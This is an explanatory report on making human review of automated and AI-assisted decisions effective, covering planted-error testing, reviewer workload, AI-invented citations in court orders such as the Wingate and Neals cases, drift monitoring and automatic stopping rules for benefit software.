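Many products include explanations of their output to help reviewers. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly changed how well people and AI performed together. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. A fluent explanation for a wrong dose may stop a doctor from looking further.

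Showing the reviewer the source lets her check a claim instead of judging how convincing the explanation sounds. If the draft says that a patient's kidneys are healthy, the screen could display the blood test and its date next to the claim. Showing sources also lets her check for invented citations, like the false quotation in the Deloitte report. Li and colleagues report that early in 2026 about one biomedical paper in 277 cited a work that didn't exist.

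A confidence score may help the organisation decide which cases to review, as in Ahuja's financial tests, where it cut the checking to 49% of items. But it doesn't seem to help people much when they are reviewing a case.

The Cigna story shows how missing information can weaken review. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay for it, calling it medically unnecessary. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because there was no earlier record of a deficiency, though van Terheyden could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified. Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that claims sent for automatic denial lacked even basic patient information, so more time alone would not have helped the first reviewer much.

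### Planting known errors

An organisation can measure what share of errors its reviewers catch by including cases it knows to be wrong. Airport security has long done this with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage and then shows the screener whether she spotted them.

The clinic could add eight deliberately wrong drafts to its 400 daily renewals, using invented patients so that no prescription can reach a pharmacy. This would add 2% to the doctors' work. The drafts should resemble mistakes the software has made, such as treating an old kidney test result as current. If they all contain absurd doses, doctors will catch nearly all of them and the clinic will learn nothing useful.

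Measuring the catch rate takes a fair number of planted errors. If doctors catch 12 of 20, the true rate could be from about 39% to 78%. Testing 100 takes the clinic about two and a half weeks, and if doctors catch 60 of them, the range narrows to 50% to 69%. An agency could then use the catch rate in its exposure estimate. With 5,000 claims a day and a 2% error rate, it makes 100 wrong decisions a day. At a 60% catch rate, reviewers stop 60 of them and 40 take effect.

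Planted errors also give reviewers more to find. If the software gets four drafts wrong each day, planting eight more triples the number of errors. This may well keep doctors more alert, but the measured catch rate then holds only while the planting continues. Doctors should know that the clinic plants errors. If the clinic punishes individuals for their results, they will start looking for signs of a fake patient instead of a wrong dose.

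### Second reviewers and minimum times

If one reviewer catches half of all errors, it is tempting to expect two to catch 75%. They will if they miss errors independently, but two people often miss the same ones. Suppose half the errors are easy, so that each reviewer catches 90% of them, and the other half are hard, so that each catches 10%. Each reviewer catches 50% overall, but the two together catch only 59%:

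0.5 × (1 − 0.1²) + 0.5 × (1 − 0.9²) = 59%

The agency would have to double its staff from 60 to 120 to gain those nine points. A second reviewer makes more sense for a small group of dangerous cases. That reviewer should not see the first reviewer's decision and should ideally have different expertise, as a pharmacist does when checking a doctor's prescription.

Some organisations consider a *time floor*, a minimum time before a reviewer can press "approve". It limits how many cases a manager can expect her to approve in a day, though it can't make her read them. With a two-minute floor, nobody can approve more than 210 cases in a seven-hour day, so an agency can't assign each reviewer 500 and claim that they were all checked. The floor should vary with the case, because two minutes is too long for a simple renewal and too short for a patient with twelve prescriptions.

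### Freedom to refuse

Mondaq's article on human review also warns of incentives that reward speed or agreement. According to ProPublica, Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. An article on the website of PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance, describes another Cigna doctor, Day, who reviewed files that nurses had prepared. She read studies and patient records before she denied coverage, and she cleared fewer cases than many of her colleagues, so a company that counted only cleared cases would rate her poorly.

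The review screen can create a similar bias. If approving a draft takes one click but rejecting it requires a written explanation, a doctor with 50 drafts left at five o'clock has a strong reason to approve. The clinic can ask for a short reason in both cases, or let her reject with one click and have a colleague work out the details. It should also leave rejections out of productivity targets, so that a reviewer isn't penalized for spending 20 minutes on a case that worries her.

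### Signs that review has stopped working

A manager can also use the correction for missed errors and false alarms to estimate how many rejections to expect. With a 2% error rate, a 50% catch rate and a 0.5% false alarm rate, the doctors should reject about six of the clinic's 400 drafts a day. If they reject only one, either the software has improved or they have stopped reading the drafts. Most warning signs have an innocent explanation, as this one does, so the clinic needs a way to check which explanation is right.

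| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers reject almost nothing | The software has improved | Catch rate on planted errors |
| Review time keeps falling | Reviewers know the cases better | Whether they still open the patient's record |
| One reviewer rejects far fewer than the others | She gets easier cases | Give several reviewers the same cases |
| Approvals arrive in bursts | She reads a batch, then submits it | Times at which she opened each file |

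Frequent overrides don't prove that human review works well. Some official guidance treats a decision as fully automated if the reviewer almost always agrees with the software. Green objects that people often make decisions worse when they override software. In several American jurisdictions, judges frequently detained defendants whom a risk tool had recommended releasing. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. A quota for overrides will produce them, but the agency still has to check whether the reviewer or the software was right.

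### What Article 14 asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate, the person in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
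- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- stop the system.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital that gives each reviewer 500 cases a day would struggle to show that it provides enough support.

These duties, which don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, describe what a reviewer must be *able* to do. Article 14 doesn't set a catch rate, a time per case or a maximum workload. Its provision on automation bias looks especially weak beside the Pakistani trial, in which doctors were still vulnerable to wrong advice after 20 hours of training. The article is more specific about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately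 confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

### How far to rely on review

Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, some insist that officials keep their discretion, and some demand "meaningful" oversight without defining it. He argues that most evidence shows people can't do what these policies require, so the policies make flawed systems look safe. He says a court that wouldn't trust a risk score on its own has little reason to trust it just because a judge can correct it. He also thinks review shifts blame from the leaders who chose a system to the frontline staff who operate it.

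In *If human oversight fails, how can we build AI systems that don't?*, management professor Michael Santoro argues for applying human judgment earlier, when the system is designed. He argues that late intervention is too slow and inconsistent, and repeats the biases the system was meant to avoid. If police officers can say what makes a particular white van suspicious, he writes, the designers should put those cues into the model.

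This works well for errors that someone can describe in advance. The clinic should use a fixed dose ceiling rather than ask a doctor, who can get bored, to make the same check 400 times a day. But a built-in limit can also be wrong in every case, as Robodebt's averaging rule was, and then the organisation needs people who will notice. It also needs them because nobody can list in advance every odd remark in a patient's notes that should make a doctor pause. Santoro himself wants managers to keep watching the results.

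The evidence for well-designed review is also stronger than readers might infer from Green's argument. The Swedish radiologists, who made every recall decision themselves, found more cancers with AI than without it. Green himself cites a study of a child-welfare tool in Pennsylvania in which staff overrode many of the software's errors. These reviewers were skilled and had their own information to compare with the output, whereas Cigna's doctors reportedly had only a diagnosis code and 1.2 seconds per case.

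Whether review works depends on the particular arrangement, so an organisation has to test its own. Green proposes requiring public agencies to do this. Before adopting a system, an agency would have to justify it in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and then get public approval. The share of planted errors that reviewers catch is the kind of evidence he asks for.

If an agency receives 5,000 claims a day and can afford only ten reviewers, they can properly read only 840 of those claims. The agency could let the software alone decide any of the other 4,160 where a mistake would be minor, visible and easy to reverse, and have caseworkers decide the rest. That would cost more than giving each reviewer 500 claims a day, but the agency could truthfully tell claimants whether anyone had read their files.

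## Placing review checkpoints in court work

More people handle a court document than handle a benefit claim, and some of them gain by finding a mistake in it. A lawyer files a brief, and the opposing lawyer reads it for weaknesses. A law clerk, the judge's legal assistant, researches the question and often drafts the order. The judge signs the order, staff enter it on the *docket* (the court's official record of the case), and other lawyers may cite it for decades.

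In court work, language models sometimes cite a judgment that no court gave, with a plausible name, volume and page number. Lawyers call this a *hallucination*. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris who keeps a database of such cases, explains that legal citations always follow the same format, so a model can easily fill in the template. No lawyer knows every past case, he says in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), so someone has to look up each citation.

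### Where someone can still catch an invented case

The table follows one dispute through a court. The review times are made up and are based on a brief that cites 30 cases, an order that relies on 15, and a reader who needs six minutes to find a cited passage and read it in context.

| Step | Check | Rough cost | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer files a brief | She opens all 30 cases | 3 hours | Very little, if she does it |
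| Court receives the brief | Software looks up each citation in a case-law database | Seconds | Real cases that the brief describes wrongly |
| Opponent replies | The opposing lawyer opens the cases | 3 hours, which the client pays for | Everything, if the opponent has no lawyer |
| Clerk drafts the order | Another clerk opens the 15 cases and compares the facts with the record | 2 hours | Mistakes both clerks would make |
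| Judge signs | She reads the draft beside the printed cases | 1 hour | Whatever she skims |
| Staff docket the order | They confirm that it is the version the judge approved | 1 minute | Errors in the approved version |
| Others rely on the order | A party asks for a correction or appeals | Days to more than a year | Harm already done |

Looking up citations automatically takes little effort, but it catches only cases that don't exist. The company LawDistrict sorted 3,609 documented errors by type, according to Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026). About 53% were invented citations, 20% were false quotations, and 26% were misdescriptions of real cases. Software could also check quotations by searching the judgment for the quoted words. Roughly a quarter of the errors would still require a person to read and understand the case.

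No court has time to read everything the parties cite. If a judge receives 20 such briefs and issues ten orders a month, her clerks would need 60 hours to open every case cited in the briefs, but only 15 to open every case the orders rely on. She would do better to run the automatic lookup on all filings and keep the careful reading for her own orders, which have legal force. Some risk remains, since an invented case in a brief may have persuaded her of a point even if her order never cites it.

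In many American courts, the winning side's lawyer sometimes drafts the order, and the judge signs it without the clerk researching it first. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out a trial court's order in a divorce case because it relied on cases that apparently didn't exist. The husband's lawyer seems to have drafted the order.

Courts usually learn of errors from opposing lawyers, according to *Judicial Notice (06.14.26)* (Lat, 2026). Lat describes how this check failed in *Withers v. Aberdeen*, a Mississippi dispute about legal fees in which lawyers on both sides filed invented cases. Judge Sharion Aycock fined the two out-of-state lawyers who had prepared the filings $2,500 and $3,500, and fined two local lawyers $1,000 each for signing the filings without reviewing them.

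A lawyer who finds an error can't safely ask the same software to fix it. In May 2026 Judge Jerry Edwards of Louisiana found seven false or misrepresented quotations in a brief. A law clerk had caught others in the first draft, and the lawyer had asked the chatbot Claude to correct them, then filed the new version without reading it. The lawyer was honest about this, and the judge fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

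Specialist research tools, which search a database of real judgments before they answer, also hallucinate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found error rates of 17% to 33% in leading products. The products have probably improved since, but a clerk who uses one still has to open the cases it cites.

### Two orders that skipped review

In July 2025, lawyers found serious errors in orders from two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi. Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked both judges whether AI was responsible. Their October replies (Neals, 2025; Wingate, 2025) together give a fairly clear account of what their staff did.

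| | Neals | Wingate |
|---|---|---|
| Who used AI | A law school intern | A law clerk |
| Tool and purpose | ChatGPT, for legal research | Perplexity, to summarise the public docket and help with the draft |
| Check skipped | Several levels of review, including cite-checking | The same |
| Who found the errors | The defendants' lawyers | The state's lawyers |
| Time before they complained | 22 days | 2 days |
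| Changes afterwards | A written AI policy and stricter review of drafts | A second clerk reviews every draft; staff print each cited case and attach it |

Neals's order was in a securities case against the drug company CorMedix. The defence complained that the order attributed statements to the defendants that they never made, attributed quotations to real judgments that don't contain them, and misstated the outcomes of some cited cases (Grassley, 2025). The intern had broken a rule against using generative AI for research or drafting. Neals had only given his staff the rule verbally, and he has since put it in writing.

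Wingate issued a *temporary restraining order*, a short-term emergency order, that stopped Mississippi from enforcing a law against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and universities. Grassley (2025) notes that the order named people who weren't parties to the case, misquoted the law and referred to declarations by four people who appear nowhere in the case. Wingate attributed the errors to "a lapse in human oversight".

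Both judges say that an early draft went onto the docket by mistake, before the usual review. Neither explains how that happened. Better research habits would reduce the errors in a draft, but the court also needs something to stop an unreviewed draft from becoming an order. The docketing system could, for example, reject any file without a record that a second clerk checked it and the judge approved that exact version. This would take a minute per order.

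Printing the cases is a good check on invented case law, because a clerk can't print a judgment that doesn't exist. But it would not have caught most of the errors in Wingate's order, which were about the parties, the evidence and the text of the law. To catch those, a reviewer would have needed the complaint, the declarations and the statute. Wingate's new rule that a second clerk must review each draft might catch such errors if that clerk compares the draft with those documents.

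Both judges say that clerks verify the results of their cite-checking tool, and that the tool has AI built in. Neither could therefore simply ban AI from chambers, so Neals distinguishes between drafting with generative AI and using ordinary research tools that now include AI whether the user wants it or not.

The judges also removed the faulty orders from public view so that nobody would cite them. That worry is reasonable, especially for people without lawyers, but removing the orders makes the errors harder to study. In Mississippi, the original remained available only because the state's lawyers had attached a copy to a motion. A court could instead leave the order on the docket with "withdrawn" stamped across each page.

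### The Fifth Circuit's ruling

Wingate replaced his order on 23 July 2025, the day after the state complained. On 28 July the news site Mississippi Today reported that the replacement still cited a 1974 school case, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, that doesn't seem to exist. The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Federal Judge's Order" "Lists Incorrect Parties," Includes "Wrong Quotes" and Nonexistent Cases* (2025) repeated the finding two days later.

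In August Wingate issued a preliminary injunction, which blocks a law until the court has decided the case. The injunction incorporated the replacement order by reference, including its citation to the invented case, *Cousins*. In October he told the Senate that he now requires staff to print every cited case. If they had gone back and checked the replacement order this way, they would have found no *Cousins* decision to print.

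The state appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas. According to the opinion, quoted in Hot Air's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026), the remaining false citation came to light at oral argument. The argument took place on 31 August 2026, 13 months after a newspaper had printed the citation. *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* (Brewer, 2026) reports that one judge asked at the hearing whether the panel could be confident that made-up citations hadn't swayed the decision.

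On 22 October 2026, in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, the court called the proceedings "a botch job", vacated the injunction and sent the case to a different judge. Wingate had described the original errors as "clerical". According to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), he maintained that they hadn't affected his core legal reasoning, but the panel didn't accept this.

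National Law Review's *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL* (2026) quotes the panel's reasons for choosing a new judge. Wingate had cut the false facts from his first order without explaining why the order should stand without them. The panel thought he would have difficulty setting aside his earlier view and might understandably be tempted to prove he had been right. It also thought the public would respect the courts less if he decided the case again, and that this would be worse than having a new judge repeat some of the work.

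The ruling makes correcting an order much more demanding. A judge who discovers that part of her order's factual basis is false could delete the false sentences in ten minutes, but she also has to decide again whether the remaining facts support the result, and write down why.

The panel overturned Wingate's order for reasons beyond the AI errors. It also held that he had misread the law, accepted the plaintiffs' claims while barely considering the state's arguments, and seemed to be pursuing a policy agenda. An order with the same legal reasoning and no invented material might well have failed on appeal too. So the case is weak evidence that a few false citations will lead an appeals court to overturn an otherwise sound injunction.

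The teachers, students and parents who had sued suffered much of the harm, although they hadn't written the order. The Los Angeles Times article *Federal appeals court clears way for Mississippi schools to enforce DEI ban* (2026) reports that the blocked parts of the law would take effect seven days after the deadline for requesting a rehearing, or after the court refused one. The plaintiffs did get some clarity, because under the ruling the law doesn't stop schools from teaching about civil rights or Martin Luther King.

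Besides Judges Wingate and Neals, Dechert describes an Oklahoma state judge who told an investigator that he had used ChatGPT for research and that his order cited two cases that don't exist.

### How common the errors are

Charlotin's database is the usual source for the scale of the problem. *AI Hallucination Cases, from Courts All Over the World* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025) reported that the database held 87 cases in May 2025. The count rose to 912 in January 2026, about 1,600 in June and more than 2,100 by October. Of the cases recorded by June, 1,116 came from the United States, 173 from Canada, 74 from Australia and 59 from Britain.

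An entry in Charlotin's database generally means that a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that a party had relied on invented material. Charlotin also includes some decisions in which someone alleged AI use but nobody confirmed it. He leaves out accusations the court didn't take up. The database therefore counts judicial decisions about AI errors, which are far fewer than the AI errors in court.

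The list misses any invented case that nobody noticed, and any that a judge noticed but silently ignored. Many state trial rulings never reach a searchable database. Readers send in some of the examples, so countries with keen contributors may look worse. We can't work out an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers or litigants prepared with AI, or how many of those had no errors.

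The United States had 574 cases in the first half of 2026, more than the 526 in all of 2025. But Keckley (2026) reports in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* that new research found the number of cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Both can be true if cases peaked early in the year. Lawyers may have started to check their citations, and models may invent fewer of them. The count may also have fallen because judges grew tired of writing about the problem, even if the errors continued.

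Canada shows no such decline. Courtready, a separate Canadian database, recorded 104 decisions in 2025 and 146 between January and late September 2026, according to Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026). By 4 November its total since 2024 had reached 284.

People without lawyers account for most of the cases, at 60% in LawDistrict's American figures and 83% of the Canadian decisions in one analysis, so a rule aimed only at lawyers would miss most of these filings. People without lawyers are also the least likely to subscribe to a legal database, and they often face an opponent who can spot the mistake.

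### Rules for lawyers and guidance for judges

The US judiciary sent interim guidance on AI to every federal court on 31 July 2025, eight days after Wingate replaced his order. A task force of judges, court managers and technical and chambers staff wrote it. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) summarises its advice. Judges and their staff should:

- not delegate core judicial work, such as deciding a case, to AI;
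- check all AI output independently;
- take extreme care with new legal questions;
- consider whether to disclose that they used AI;
- remember that they answer for the result.

The guidance also encourages courts to define which tasks staff may use AI for. These are suggestions, and each judge has to turn them into a procedure. The instruction to "verify all output" wouldn't have helped Neals or Wingate much, since both already had a verification procedure and an unreviewed draft bypassed it in each case. The Administrative Office said in October 2025 that it did not track incidents involving AI in court filings nationally, so it would struggle to tell whether the guidance works.

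Courts disagree about whether lawyers need a special rule for using AI. In late 2023 the Fifth Circuit proposed requiring lawyers to certify either that they hadn't used generative AI or that a person had checked its output, but it dropped the proposal in June 2024. Lawyers already vouch for their filings by signing them, and courts can punish them for baseless ones. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit cited its inherent power to sanction abuse of the judicial process, but said that invented citations show "no sign of abating".

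Other courts and legislatures prefer an explicit duty to verify. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has proposed a verification rule. UNC Law Library describes a 2026 change to one state's court rules under which filings must verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". California's SB 574, as the state Senate passed it in January 2026, would bar lawyers from filing any citation they had not personally read and verified.

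A certificate takes a minute to sign and can't detect errors, and a careless lawyer will sign it without checking the brief. It may still help a tenant who is representing herself and doesn't know that a chatbot can invent a judgment, if the form includes a plain warning and the address of a free website where she can look up cases. California's wording also has an advantage over a vague duty to "review" AI output, because it specifies what the lawyer has to do with each case.

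Punishment has been uneven. Recorded fines in the cases LawDistrict examined total over $1.15 million, but many courts only issue a warning. In Canada, about 77% of the filings in one analysis led to a warning or no recorded sanction. Leniency makes sense for a confused first-time litigant, but less sense for a lawyer. Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana appeals judge who serves on the American Bar Association's AI task force, told AFP that he couldn't understand why lawyers still don't read the cases.

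None of these filing rules covers a draft written in a judge's chambers. The senior judiciary of England and Wales updated its AI guidance for judges in October 2025. *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority* (Lee) quotes the guidance's explanation of hallucinations, which mentions gaps in training data and the statistical nature of the models. The guidance makes judges personally responsible for whatever they issue in their name. It accepts AI for summarising text and administrative work, but doesn't recommend it for legal analysis or research that the judge can't verify independently.

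That division by task is more useful than a general warning to be careful, because a judge can see from it where to stop using AI. It would have discouraged the New Jersey intern's research, but it might have allowed the Mississippi clerk's summary of the docket, which produced worse errors. Summaries therefore also need to be checked against the documents.

### Adding one task at a time

Schlegel has published a ten-phase framework for judges who want to use AI in chambers. Dividing the work into phases lets a court permit AI in one phase but not the next, and shows where a person has to take over.

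Checking the format of filings is a sensible place to start, since a missing page number is easy to verify and fix. India's Supreme Court worked with the Indian Institute of Technology Madras on software to identify defects in electronic filings, and gave a prototype to 200 lawyers for comment.

A court that wanted to go further could use a plan like this one, which is made up:

| Stage | What the software does | What a person checks |
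|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks for missing pages, signatures and case numbers | Every filing it would return |
| 2 | Summarises the record, with a page reference for each statement | Each reference the order will rely on |
| 3 | Suggests relevant cases | A clerk opens and prints each one |
| 4 | Drafts scheduling and other routine orders | The judge reads the whole order |
| 5 | Drafts contested orders from the judge's own notes | A second clerk checks it against the record, then the judge decides whether the reasons are hers |

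The gate before the last stage has to be strict, because one order contains many chances for error. Suppose clerks check 250 AI-suggested citations and find none that are false. By the rule of three, up to 1.2% could still be false. If an order relies on 15 citations and the errors are independent, the chance that it contains at least one false citation could be as high as:

1 − (1 − 0.012)^15 ≈ 17%

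The clerks would need about 4,500 citations, or 300 orders, without an error to show that fewer than 1% of orders contain one. A busy court could collect that many in a year or two. A single judge who issues ten orders a month would need two and a half years, and the provider would almost certainly change the software in that time, so she should plan to keep checking every citation.

In the final stage, the judge writes down the outcome and her main reasons before she sees a draft. If the software writes first, she may end up defending a decision that isn't fully her own, for the same reasons that reviewers generally accept machine output. Appeals judges worry about this too. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026) reports that the Fifth Circuit, in a Texas election case in February 2026, repeated Grassley's remark that AI "must not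 be a substitute for legal judgment".

### When software drafts the award

The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that runs private dispute resolution, reverses that order. In November 2025 it introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties agree to settle on documents alone. The software reads the claims and evidence and summarises each side's position, and the parties can correct the summary. The software then assesses the merits and drafts the award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and signs it.

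Letting the parties correct the summary is a valuable checkpoint that most courts lack. A builder can tell at once that the software has confused two invoices, a mistake an arbitrator might never notice. If Wingate had shown both sides a list of the parties and declarations in his draft, they would probably have found the errors in minutes. A court could do this without revealing how it planned to rule.

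The arbitrator's own review is weaker than it sounds, because she starts from a finished award with a winner and it is easiest to agree. American courts won't normally overturn an award just because the arbitrator got the facts or the law wrong, only for something like fraud, bias or exceeding her powers. An error she misses may therefore be permanent, while a trial judge's error can still be appealed.

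The association has also limited the risk by using the software in disputes that are mostly about money, where both sides have chosen the process and nobody has to judge whether a witness is lying. It could hide the draft award from some arbitrators to see how much the software influences their decisions, as the clinic could hide some drafts from its doctors.

The Senate's version of California's SB 574 would bar arbitrators from delegating any part of their decision-making to generative AI. Whether that covers an award the software drafts and a person approves depends, as in the insurance cases, on how much the person really decides.

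### Backlogs and the claim to a human judge

The best argument for AI in courts is again the cost of delay. A worker who waits two years for unpaid wages may have lost her flat by the time she wins. Drafting software could help, but only if checking takes less time than it saves. Suppose judges at a small-claims court have 54,000 minutes a month and spend 60 on each case:

cases decided per month = judges' minutes ÷ (drafting minutes + checking minutes)

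Suppose a court's judges spend an hour on each case and decide 900 a month. If 1,000 new cases arrive each month, the backlog grows by 100. With drafting software, the judges might spend 30 minutes on each case and another 15 checking the draft, which would let them decide 1,200 and cut the backlog by 200 a month. If checking takes 30 minutes, they still decide only 900. A manager under pressure to clear the backlog will be tempted to shorten the checking, since that is the only part of the calculation she can change by instruction.

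AI also adds to judges' work through the documents litigants file. Marie-Anne Paquette, chief justice of Quebec's Superior Court, observed in August 2026 that people without lawyers now file better-written documents with more fictitious references, which courts have to verify one by one. The better writing helps people who could never have afforded a lawyer explain their cases clearly, and Charlotin points out that parties sometimes win despite invented citations because they were right on the merits. A court that throws out every filing with a false citation would deny some of these people a hearing.

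Litigants have a claim to a human judge even if judges are no more accurate than AI, because a losing party can ask a judge to listen, and the judge must give reasons that she is willing to defend in public and before a higher court. In ABA Journal's *Who or what is to blame*, former federal judge Shira Scheindlin says that the judge is responsible for the final opinion, however talented the law clerks. Judges have relied on clerks' drafts for generations, so the objection to AI drafting can't be that judges should write without help. But a clerk can tell the judge that a passage worried her, and the judge can ask her what she read.

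A litigant's claim to a human judge is stronger in some cases than in others. A parent who may lose custody of a child has good reason to insist that a person hear her and decide. Two companies arguing over an $8,000 invoice may sensibly prefer a decision from software within a month. Consent is a fair way to tell these cases apart if each side has a real alternative. If the wait for a human judge is two years, a worker who needs her wages now will accept the software whatever she thinks of it. A court that offers the choice therefore also has to keep the wait for a judge short.

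## Monitoring, stopping and changing a system in use

A judge can read every order before she signs it, but a benefits agency in the later stages of deployment reads only a sample of its software's decisions and learns of other errors from indirect signs. Most of these signs can look normal while the system is failing.

| Signal | What it can reveal | Why it may look healthy during a failure |
|---|---|---|
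| Overrides | Outputs that reviewers think are wrong | Reviewers have stopped reading |
| Escalations | Cases the software treats as unusual | The software is confident and wrong |
| Appeals | Decisions that people contest | People give up, or don't know they can appeal |
| Complaints | Harm that people notice | The agency is hard to reach |
| Shifts in inputs | New kinds of case, or missing information | The law has changed but the claims haven't |
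| Later outcomes | Whether the decision was right | The bad outcomes haven't happened yet |

Counts also need a denominator. If monthly refusals fall from 600 to 300 and appeals fall from 60 to 40, the share of refusals that people appeal rises from 10% to 13%. An agency that looks only at the number of appeals may think its decisions have improved. Lin and colleagues describe other problems in American crash reports for self-driving cars. Some companies can learn more than others about their own crashes, and several reports may describe the same crash. Similarly, a clinic that makes it easy to report a wrong prescription will probably receive more reports than a careless clinic.

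Shifts in inputs are useful because staff can see them the same day, without knowing which decisions were right. Lenders often measure them with the *population stability index*, which adds up one term for each group of cases:

index = sum of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

A common rule of thumb is to take no action when the index is below 0.1 and to investigate when it is above 0.25. Suppose the share of claimants with two employers rises from 10% to 20%. The index would be only about 0.08, so an agency following this rule would do nothing. But if the software gets most of those claims wrong, its errors would have roughly doubled. The agency should therefore separately track any group it knows is difficult for the software.

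A system's decisions can become wrong even when its inputs are stable. If the legislature raises the income limit for a benefit on 1 July and nobody updates the software, claims made on 2 July will look like those made on 30 June. The software will wrongly refuse everyone whose income falls between the old and new limits.

Outcomes that arrive late can make a growing system look better than it is. Suppose a bank uses software to approve loans, and 1% of them default within six months and 4% within two years. If the bank doubles its lending, many of its loans will be new, so its overall default rate may fall even if the software has begun to approve worse borrowers. The bank should compare loans of the same age, such as this spring's and last spring's, each six months after they were made.

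The agency can also give the software the same few hundred old claims every night. If the answers change more than they usually do from one run to the next, someone has probably changed the software or a model it relies on. According to FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target*, a discussion paper by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) suggests periodic tests of this kind for medical devices that use generative AI, along with clinicians' review of samples. The reviews can reveal changes in the patients, which tests on a fixed set of old cases can't detect.

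### Limits that act before a decision leaves

A weekly report is too slow for a system that can do serious damage in an hour. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives the example of a faulty share-trading program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If staff take two minutes to notice, it will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

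The SEC's Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to check orders automatically before sending them. The broker sets a credit limit for each customer and a capital limit for its own trading, and its systems must reject any order that would exceed them. The systems must also be reasonably designed to block orders that look like mistakes, such as duplicates or orders priced far from the market.

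Some brokers wanted to count only completed trades towards the limits. The SEC insisted on counting orders as they go out, because a firm can build up a huge exposure before it learns which orders have gone through. It let brokers discount orders that were unlikely to be filled, if they kept checking how accurately they estimated that likelihood.

With narrow exceptions, the controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". Before the rule, some brokers relied on customers' assurances that they had suitable controls. A broker must also review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule. The rule doesn't protect a firm that fails to build the limits, as happened at Knight Capital a year after brokers had to comply. *Market Access Rule*, from the brokers' self-regulatory body FINRA, describes firms that let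 a trading venue set their thresholds or that use vendors' tools without understanding them.

A benefits agency can apply three of these ideas by checking decisions before letters go out, setting the limits itself, and running the check on a system that the software's provider can't switch off.

### A stopping rule for benefit claims

Suppose the agency's software now decides 1,000 of its 5,000 daily claims alone and normally refuses 10% of them. It prepares letters during the day, and the agency sends them at six in the evening. A made-up stopping rule could have four parts:

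- *Daily cap*: The software decides at most 1,200 claims. Any others go to caseworkers.
- *Refusal trigger*: If the software refuses more than 12% of the day's claims, or 11% of the week's, a separate program holds that day's refusals before they leave.
- *While the stop lasts*: Approvals still go out, but caseworkers decide every claim the software would refuse.
- *Restart*: Anyone on duty can stop the software. Only the head of claims, or a named deputy, can restart it, in writing, after a caseworker has decided 20 of the held refusals afresh.

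The cap limits the damage on a day when the trigger fails. If a bad version gets 20% of claims wrong, it can make at most 240 wrong decisions that day, however many claims arrive. The agency may need a higher cap after a factory closes and thousands of people apply. FINRA expects brokers to document why they change a threshold and to ensure that temporary changes are reversed. The agency could similarly set the higher cap to expire after a week.

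If only caseworkers may refuse claims, the agency can apply the trigger to the share of claims that the software declines to approve. The agency also needs a lower limit, because a sudden fall in refusals may mean that the software has started to approve every claim.

The agency has to weigh false alarms against missed faults when it chooses the trigger. The table covers two faults, each of which makes the software refuse everyone in a particular group, such as people with two employers. One group makes 5% of claims and the other makes 2%. The figures assume that refusals otherwise vary from day to day only by chance.

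| Hold refusals above | False alarms | Chance of catching the 5% fault on the first day | Chance of catching the 2% fault on the first day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | About one a month | Over 99% | 59% |
| 12% | About one a quarter | 99% | 40% |
| 13% | About one in four years | 90% | 11% |

None of these daily triggers reliably detects the smaller fault. The weekly limit of 11% would catch it about 96% of the time, with roughly one false alarm in two years. But if the fault began on a Monday and went undetected until the Friday check, about 70 people would already have received wrong refusals.

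Before the restart, the caseworker spends about a day on her 20 claims. If the larger fault is present, about 31% of the held refusals are wrong, so she is almost certain to see at least one wrong refusal. With the smaller fault, about 15% are wrong, and she has a 96% chance of finding at least one, provided she recognises it.

A trigger based on the number of refusals can still miss faults. If the software starts refusing 20 people who qualify and approving 20 who don't, that number stays the same, so the agency also needs to read a random sample of decisions.

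### False alarms and stops that do harm

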